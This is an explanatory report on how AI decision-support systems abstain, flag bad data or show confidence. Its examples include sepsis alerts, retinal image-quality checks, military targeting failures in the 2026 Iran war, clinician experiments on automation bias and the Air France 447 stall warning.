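An empty set is also a weak sign that a patient is unfamiliar, because it depends on the confidence level. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the same patient gets an empty set at 60% confidence, "survival" at 85% and both outcomes at 95%. The system also measures strangeness by the model's predicted probabilities, so a very unusual patient can go undetected if the model is confident. COMPOSER reduces this problem by comparing new patients directly with stored ones.

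### What should a nurse do with "indeterminate"?

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by amount of missing data. If many results are missing, for example, the system could recommend more blood tests. They also suggest monitoring the rate of indeterminate cases weekly or monthly, since an increase could mean that the model needs retraining.

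Telling staff about every indeterminate hour would create a new burden. In a 20-bed intensive care unit with an indeterminate rate of 25%, staff would receive about five such notices every hour, compared with roughly one false alarm. Most of the notices would concern patients without sepsis. It would probably be better to notify staff only when a patient has been indeterminate for several hours or when a specific missing test could resolve the uncertainty.

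The version San Diego hospitals used alerted nurses only when the risk score exceeded a threshold. Patients labeled indeterminate would apparently produce no alert, just like low-risk patients, so nurses would not know when the system had declined to judge. This design avoids false alarms but does not correct the false reassurance that Shashikumar and colleagues warn about.

### Did COMPOSER reduce sepsis deaths?

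UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Its alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's record. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

Boussina and colleagues studied 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch and 1,152 from the five months after it. They estimated that COMPOSER reduced deaths in hospital by 17%, which would mean 22 more survivors. The observed death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a relative fall of about 8%. The 17% estimate is relative to 11.4%, the death rate that a statistical model predicted for those five months without COMPOSER.

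Some adjustment is reasonable, because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. The model also adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and how busy the departments were. But more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the predicted rise in deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction, 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, is also wide.

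Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients but did not change significantly at the specialist centre. Both hospitals used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement projects at the time, but the launch itself could have made staff more alert to sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rates the study at moderate risk of bias because other changes during those months could explain the result.

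Earlier antibiotics are a plausible explanation for the benefit. Patients got them sooner when the nurse replied to the alert by promising to notify a doctor, as happened with just over half of the alerts. However, nurses may have chosen that reply for the most obviously ill patients. The study also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study does not show that abstention helped, because, like PRAIM, it did not test a version of the system that judged every case.

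### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

The 2025 version of COMPOSER looks for more information when the risk score is close to the alert threshold. These borderline cases are different from the indeterminate ones, which the second module stops before scoring. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a positive blood culture.

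A separate calculator, not the language model, makes the diagnosis. It uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. This division of work seems to improve detection. The combined system detected 72.1% of sepsis cases with the calculator, but only 34.4% when the developers instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis.

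Shashikumar and colleagues ran the system on 754 live emergency visits in 2024. Of its alerts, 58.2% were correct, compared with 25.1% for the original COMPOSER, and both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. Staff did not see the alerts, so the test did not measure the effect on care.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the improvement. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. In actual use, sepsis ranking second to fifth could also set off a false alarm. Some false alarms were still useful, since two doctors who reviewed 50 of them agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection.

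### "Insufficient image quality"

Image checks have a practical advantage over checks on medical records, because staff can often take another picture while the patient is still there. One example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Clinics look for it in photographs of the back of the eye.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its separate algorithms for image quality and diagnosis. The quality algorithm checks the focus, colour balance and exposure of four photographs, and whether they show the right area of the retina. Within seconds, the operator can see whether the images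 are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the quality. If repeated attempts fail, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils.

The trial ran in ten primary care clinics, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops. Experts had established the correct diagnosis for 852 participants, and 33 of these (4%) still received a final result of "insufficient image quality".

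Ten of those 33 (30%) had retinopathy serious enough to need referral, compared with 24% of the participants who received a diagnosis. The sample is too small to show that rejected patients are at higher risk, but it is clearly not safe to just send them home. A clinic that treated the output as a technical failure and did nothing more would have missed all ten.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

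Google tried a similar check in clinics with fewer resources. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses across eleven Thai clinics. They found a tension between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could produce.

The system rejected more than a fifth of images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening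 for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a rejection rate of 8% to 39% for images in Thailand.

The American figure of 4% is not directly comparable with the Thai figures, because it counts patients after several attempts and sometimes eye drops, while the Thai figures count images. But those extra attempts help make a strict check workable, and a clinic with a long queue and a dark room has less opportunity to make them.

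The threshold may not have been too strict, despite the nurses' complaint. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes earlier Thai data in which a regional grader and the algorithm sometimes disagreed about whether an image could be graded for retinopathy. Expert adjudicators reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time. A nurse may also be right that an eye is healthy even though the photograph is too poor to show it.

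The larger problem was that patients whose images the system rejected had to travel to a specialist. Before the trial, nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for a result. If the clinics had kept that route for rejected images, a specialist could have read those that were still readable and spared some patients the journey. In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy and the specialists 84.8%, and both correctly cleared patients at almost the same rate. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable images. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* credits immediate feedback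 to the photographer with reducing the number of ungradable images in the Thai programme.

### Checks that reject too little

A lenient check avoids these disruptions but can let unusable images through. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders found the images of 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only four of those. Software might occasionally read an image that a person cannot, but 21 of the 50 eyes had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the system rejected none of those 21.

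In another Indian study, a quality check made both kinds of mistake. Field workers going house to house photographed 20,489 eyes with handheld cameras. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that the algorithm accepted 91% of gradable images but also 35% of ungradable ones. About four in ten of the images it rejected were ones that people could grade. Its developers had trained it on photographs of dilated eyes, but the field workers did not use dilating drops, so the quality check itself was subject to a distribution shift.

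The best threshold for an image check depends on what happens after a rejection. If staff can take another photograph within a minute, a strict threshold causes little delay. If patients have to travel for an examination, some may never have it. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a northern Indian programme that sent people with ungradable images to the district hospital. A patient with a cataract may need that referral anyway, because another photograph will probably be just as cloudy.

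## How do warnings about data fail to reach the decision?

A check on the data helps only if its result reaches the person making the decision and that person acts on it. This step failed in two incidents during the 2026 US war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles destroyed a school that military records still listed as a naval facility. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Most of what is known about both comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

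### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. A September Bloomberg article, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

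The Pentagon began an internal investigation in March but had not released the findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, planned it with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images and intercepted communications. Commanders can use Maven to list targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), 20 soldiers using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

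A ranking by importance does not show how good the evidence for each target is. Suppose a naval headquarters scores 9 out of 10 for importance and a radar station scores 6. If analysts last checked the headquarters ten years ago and the radar station last week, the headquarters still comes first. A planner who sees only the order can't tell that the headquarters most needs checking.

### A note in a separate system

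In June, Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, according to the Los Angeles Times version of the report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

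The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the lists of places the military must not strike, so one wrong record can both put a school on the target list and keep it off the protected list.

Old images were only part of the problem. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. But satellite pictures show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018, so the images officials used probably already showed a school. Newer images might have prompted another look, but someone would still have had to notice the change and correct the record that planners used.

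Any data-quality flag can get lost if people store it separately from the data it describes. A radiographer might write "patient moved" in a log that neither the X-ray system nor the doctor reads. The flag has to be part of the record, so that every list made from the record includes it.

### Alerts that commanders set aside

CNN reported in July that other warnings did reach senior commanders. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as out of date, and that commanders had approved strikes anyway. The commanders received messages that the information "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Two of the sources said that commanders had wanted to avoid delay and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. The school's own record may not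 have been among those flagged.

Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Aydogan (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left many fixed sites unverified. That order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change, and a strike on a fixed site can usually wait for a check.

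Updating every old record would have taken months. Starting in 2017, US intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand records on North Korea. If they updated 4,000 records in exactly a year, their pace was about 330 a month. If 600 of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran carried an alert, updating their records at that pace would have taken nearly two months.

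A quick search would have been much less work. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Searching for ten minutes on each of 600 targets would take 100 hours, or one day's work for about 13 people. Such a search would miss some errors, but it might well have caught this one.

Still, a commander might understandably ignore the alerts. If six of the 600 flagged targets were really civilian sites, 99% of the alerts would concern legitimate targets. The reasoning behind Chow's rule supports checking all 600 if a mistaken strike is more than 100 times as bad as a check, assuming the check always finds the error. A strike on a school clearly meets that condition. But the commander faces the delay immediately, while the mistake may come to light much later or not at all.

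Pentagon doctrine didn't make the alerts harder to dismiss. Bloomberg's June report describes target vetting, a review of the intelligence behind a target, as an "optional process" that a commander may add once the target list is ready. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, so the vetting either left out the school or failed to correct its record. If a named officer had to record a reason for every override, ignoring an alert would take some effort.

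### Staff who expected Maven to check

According to Bloomberg's September report, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets, though the officials who described this expectation did not know where it came from. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

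An entry without a warning looks current to someone who believes that Maven checks for old data. It is unclear whether the alerts in CNN's report appeared in Maven. If they didn't, staff could have been looking at an entry without a warning for a target that another system had marked as out of date.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function fills the gap, but it also gives staff more reason to trust targets it doesn't flag. Palantir has not published how many errors the function misses.

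The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have checked the target independently. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts.

### Did AI nominate the school?

No public evidence establishes that AI nominated the school. People had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and staff entered it into Maven with that classification. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site then emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Their account does not make clear how much of the recommendation came from Maven's ranking and how much from its users.

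In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. Semafor argued that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts can. But Maven had the false record, and the school still ended up among the recommendations. Semafor's argument may hold for a system that searches public sources for every target.

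The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September did list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. Both accounts can be right. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and some of the staff who later used it assumed the software would detect the error.

### A chatbot's error in a standard report

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the cargo-ship incident for CNN in September. An intelligence report had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises how the claim arose:

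1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which then circulated through the military.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

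CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. It is also unclear whether the chatbot expressed any uncertainty that the formatting could have removed.

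The standard format made the claim more convincing in either case. Military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. They would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the sources. Suppose a chatbot answers that a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, "which could be used to enrich uranium". A second program, asked for a short report in the usual style, might write that the ship "is carrying uranium enrichment equipment". The report would then omit both the word "could" and the fact that the claim came from a chatbot.

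Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

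Human review did work in this case, but very late. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single operation with obvious diplomatic risks, which may be why officials went back to the evidence. The school, by contrast, was one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in 24 hours.

### Would an abstaining system have helped?

A system that could abstain would not have recovered the analyst's 2019 note. A model can assess only the information it receives. The Minab record described an ordinary military facility, with nothing obviously missing or impossible, so a model could have assigned it very high confidence.

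A rule based on the age of the data might have worked better. If the system had refused to rank any target that nobody had verified in the past two years, the school would probably have stayed off the list. For that to work, the record would have to show when somebody last checked what the building was used for, not just when somebody last opened the file. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which could have revealed the conflict too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like these in AI tools and therefore do not get them.

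Abstention would have made warnings that data was out of date harder to ignore. A target on which the system abstains stays off the list unless someone adds it, whereas a target with an alert stays on unless someone removes it, which matters when people are in a hurry. But commanders who were willing to dismiss alerts could also have added the targets by hand or switched off the abstention rule. With 600 of 1,000 targets missing on the eve of a war, they would have been under pressure to do so. Deferring the cases to Centcom's civilian-harm team would not have solved this, because at ten minutes per target, one person would have needed two and a half weeks to review them.

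Abstention could also have strengthened the mistaken belief that Maven was checking the intelligence. If a system sometimes declines a target, staff may assume that it has examined all the others just as carefully. The display would need to show which checks the system had done, for example "location confirmed, current use not checked".

Abstention would have been most useful in the case of the cargo ship. If the chatbot had replied that it could not identify the cargo from the manifest, the false report would probably never have existed. But the chatbot would first have had to recognise that its evidence was too weak, which language models often fail to do. Abstention in the formatting step would have helped little, because a model can format a false claim as easily as a true one. That step needed to keep a record of where each claim came from, perhaps in a required field reading "cargo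 identified by chatbot, not verified by analyst". An officer who read that line might have asked to see the manifest before any aircraft took off.

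## Do people decide better when a system shows confidence or abstains?

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested 259 US clinicians and found that they were more likely to leave a condition untreated when the system declined to judge it. This partly contradicts the usual assumption, in estimates of how much abstention helps, that a person who gets no advice on a case will decide as they would have without a system. The evidence on confidence displays is also mixed, and much of it comes from short experiments.

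### Confidence displays for pilots

A pilot who knows that an icing aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right this time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, see this as one reason decision aids in aviation lead to automation bias. They tested a display that continually updated the aid's confidence and showed how it had changed. People's trust matched the aid's reliability better with this display than when they knew only its overall reliability.

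Someone who trusts a system exactly as much as its accuracy warrants can still make the wrong decision. If an aid for locating ice reports 55% confidence, a pilot who rightly distrusts it has to work out where the ice is by other means, and may do no better than the aid. A confidence display is therefore likely to help most when the operator knows something the system doesn't.

The form of the advice also matters. In another icing study, Sarter and co-authors compared *status displays*, which report a condition such as ice on the tail, with *command displays*, which tell the pilot what to do. Both kinds helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than the baseline, and the drop was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and co-authors suggest that status displays may be the better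 choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In a hospital, this would mean displaying "pneumonia likely" instead of "start antibiotics".

### Learning to correct an overconfident system

People often accept answers with high confidence scores and reject those with low ones (e.g. Zhang et al., 2020, cited in Li and Steyvers, 2026). This habit causes mistakes when the scores are badly calibrated, so in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested whether 200 people could adjust to such scores.

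Each person watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score for which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the scores meant. After every judgement, they found out whether they had been correct. The simulated AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its scores followed a different pattern in each.

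| The AI's confidence | Best rule | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence almost completely. Among those shown overconfident scores, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people shown reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of people in the other groups.

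Li and Steyvers model the learning with log-odds, where L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

L(v) = b + w × L(c)

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's belief that the AI is right, b is their baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to c. People started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, so when the AI stated 50% confidence, they believed it was about 65% likely to be right, and when it stated 90%, about 89%.

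After each trial, the person compares v with the result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference times a learning rate is the change in b, and that product times L(c) is the change in w. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both, one wrong answer at 90% confidence would lower the person's belief that the next such answer is right from 89% to about 76%. People were in effect recalibrating the AI in their heads, since temperature scaling for a system with two labels uses the same formula, with b set to 0 and w to 1/T.

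If people can do this, Li and Steyvers suggest, designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration. That seems risky outside the laboratory, where a radiologist may wait weeks for the true diagnosis and a police officer who drops a correct lead may never find out. The scores in the experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the best rule would have been right 97% of the time. A system that reports 90% confidence for nearly everything would give people no such pattern to learn.

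### A trauma display with recommendations and risk scores

Emergency teams have much less time to interpret a score. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians trained in trauma care about two minutes for each of 12 simulated patients, to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. The clinicians had no AI for three patients and a display summarising the findings for another three. For the other six, the display also gave recommendations and risk scores, and a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

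The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the full display as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7), and decisions took no longer. The summary alone made no significant difference, and the full display was not significantly better than the summary.

The risk score always appeared together with a recommendation, so the study can't isolate the score's effect. Even their combined effect is unclear, because they appeared only at the end of the spoken case report, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already moved on. Among final answers chosen before the end of the report, 64% were right with the full display and 55% with the summary alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap could arise because the early group excludes clinicians who later corrected a mistake. The rest may be due to chance or differences between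 the cases.

Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with a correct recommendation and those made with an incorrect one. Late advice may have little influence because people have often already made up their minds.

Physicians who helped with the design wanted clear advice. Of 19 who answered a survey, 17 wanted to see recommended treatments and 15 wanted the patient's probability of needing one, but only three wanted information about the model's performance. Some found risk levels hard to interpret. One asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" This preference conflicts with the advice from the icing study, where wrong commands did the most damage.

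### What clinicians did when the AI abstained

Jabbour and colleagues used real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient struggles to breathe. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a long-term lung disease. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three decisions.

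Each clinician judged nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and at least one score was wrong in three of these six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the display replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before continuing, this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

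The main results cover only the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| False positives (treatment given but not needed) | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| False negatives (treatment needed but not given) | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

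The fall from 62% to 50% is clear evidence of automation bias among clinicians. Accuracy was 55% when the wrong advice was withheld, which was not significantly below 62%. But Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only against the cases without AI, so it is uncertain whether withholding the advice improved accuracy over 50%.

Abstention removed nearly all the additional false positives but none of the additional false negatives. For a patient with pneumonia, wrong advice is a score on the "unlikely" side of the scale. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the AI abstained as when it gave such scores, so many of them may have interpreted an abstention as a "no".

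Whether abstention helped therefore depends on how harmful each type of error is. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment and 100 do not. If every error counts as 1, the total is 71 without AI, 96 with wrong advice and 83 with abstention. If a missed treatment counts as 20 and an unnecessary one as 1, as in the earlier pneumonia example, the totals are 660, 875 and 881, so abstention is no better than wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure, where delayed antibiotics can be dangerous.

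### Why would a deferral lead to missed treatments?

Suppose the display shows 85% for heart failure and defers on pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how the clinician responds. The clinician may take the deferral to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, even after confirming that it doesn't mean this. Or heart failure may come to mind more easily because its score is on the screen, an example of *availability bias*. Clearer wording might prevent the misreading but probably not the availability bias. Preventing that bias might require hiding every score until the clinician has recorded a judgement on each condition. The experiment didn't test either remedy.

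The order of the cases may also explain the results. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have treated less in later cases because they were tired or hurried. This could have raised false negatives in both groups. It would also have lowered false positives, which were no higher than in the cases without AI for the group whose AI abstained.

Experience with AI might reduce the problem. False negatives rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention among clinicians who had not used a decision-support tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. However, the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

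The experiment also filtered out wrong advice unusually well. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. This let them separate people's reaction to abstention from the quality of the filter. A hospital system has to rely on its own confidence, so clinicians would also lose some useful advice and still see some wrong advice. In the first X-ray example, a 90% confidence threshold withheld 400 judgements, of which 290 (73%) were right.

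### When a deferral message made people more accurate

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had found a more encouraging result with wildlife photographs. They asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 images from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred on all 80, but the display mentioned this for only half of them. It also showed the AI's prediction for half. This gave four combinations, with the following accuracy:

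| | No deferral message | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | About 56% | About 59% |

The figures in the bottom row follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they were told the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, although the study did not measure how long people looked at the images. In the PRAIM screening study, by contrast, radiologists spent less time on examinations tagged as normal.

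The predictions lowered accuracy partly because the researchers had chosen images so that half the predictions were wrong. With no deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same images, so correct predictions often matched what people already thought. Given these gains and losses, showing a prediction improves accuracy only if it is right more than 63% of the time.

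Jabbour and colleagues point to an important difference between the two experiments. The wildlife task had one question, and the AI withheld its whole answer, whereas the clinicians had three questions per patient and could still see the AI's other scores. The tasks also differ in that looking harder at a photograph may reveal a distant zebra, but rereading a case summary may not reveal anything new. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different expertise.

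### Do users lose faith in a system that abstains?

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found no sign that their 108 participants saw an abstaining system as less competent. Participants judged whether each of 30 phrases, taken from shoppers' descriptions, referred to a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For these, the system gave one group correct suggestions, gave a second group wrong ones, and abstained for the third.

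On the ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time when the system made a correct suggestion, 69% when it abstained and 42% when it made a wrong suggestion. Compared with abstention, a correct suggestion therefore raised accuracy by 7 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 27. If the system's suggestions were right with probability q, people's accuracy would be 76q + 42(1 − q), which exceeds 69% only when q is above about 79%. The threshold for the wildlife photographs was 63%, so a developer can't use the threshold from one task for another.

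The three groups gave the system similar ratings for performance, competence and trustworthiness. For example, its performance scored 5.89 out of 7 when it abstained and 6.00 when it gave correct suggestions. However, the task was short and had nothing at stake, and the instructions had explained that the system would sometimes not reach a decision. The Thai nurses whose patients had to travel after a rejected photograph were much less tolerant.

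People were also bad at judging how the system affected them. More than half of those who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. Interviewing operators is therefore a weak way to check for automation bias.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, describes a warning that stopped while the aircraft was still in danger.

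Ice crystals probably blocked Air France 447's airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls repeatedly raised it.

The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a limit. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle reliably, so the system rejects their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This rule helps prevent false alarms. On Air France 447, it also stopped the warning while the aircraft was still in a deep stall, with an angle of attack of about 40 degrees.

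When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions the pilot then wrongly raised the nose, and the warning stopped. The crew had no indication that the system had stopped evaluating the angle, so the silence was not a proper abstention.

BEA does not establish that the pilots took the warning's silence as a sign of safety. The crew never mentioned the warning, even though it had earlier sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They may not have recognised it, because another alert was filling the cockpit with noise, or they may have thought it was false. BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent, but that the stopping and starting may have confused the captain, who had been resting and came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

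A second display, the *flight director*, may have misled the pilot more directly. It shows crossbars that guide the pilot's steering. During the emergency, the bars disappeared and came back several times without any action by the crew. BEA argues this made them more credible, because pilots would assume the bars appeared only when their guidance was valid. At times they guided the pilot to raise the nose, when recovering from the stall required lowering it. BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the pilot, although it can't be sure he followed them.

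The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the crew got no clear message about it. Each system reported only how it was affected, such as the autopilot switching off. BEA recommended that the European regulator consider a dedicated warning for such cases. It also called for a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and of whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves.

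### Rules for displays

The evidence supports some rules more strongly than others:

- When a system stops judging, it should display a message with the reason. An X-ray system could show "Pneumonia not assessed: image too dark" instead of a blank field or a low score. Air France 447 is a strong argument against silence, but the clinicians' experiment suggests that a message alone may not prevent misreading.
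- When a system abstains, it should normally hide its prediction. Adding the prediction to the deferral message lowered accuracy in the wildlife experiment. The participants were almost all members of the public, so this rule needs testing with professionals.
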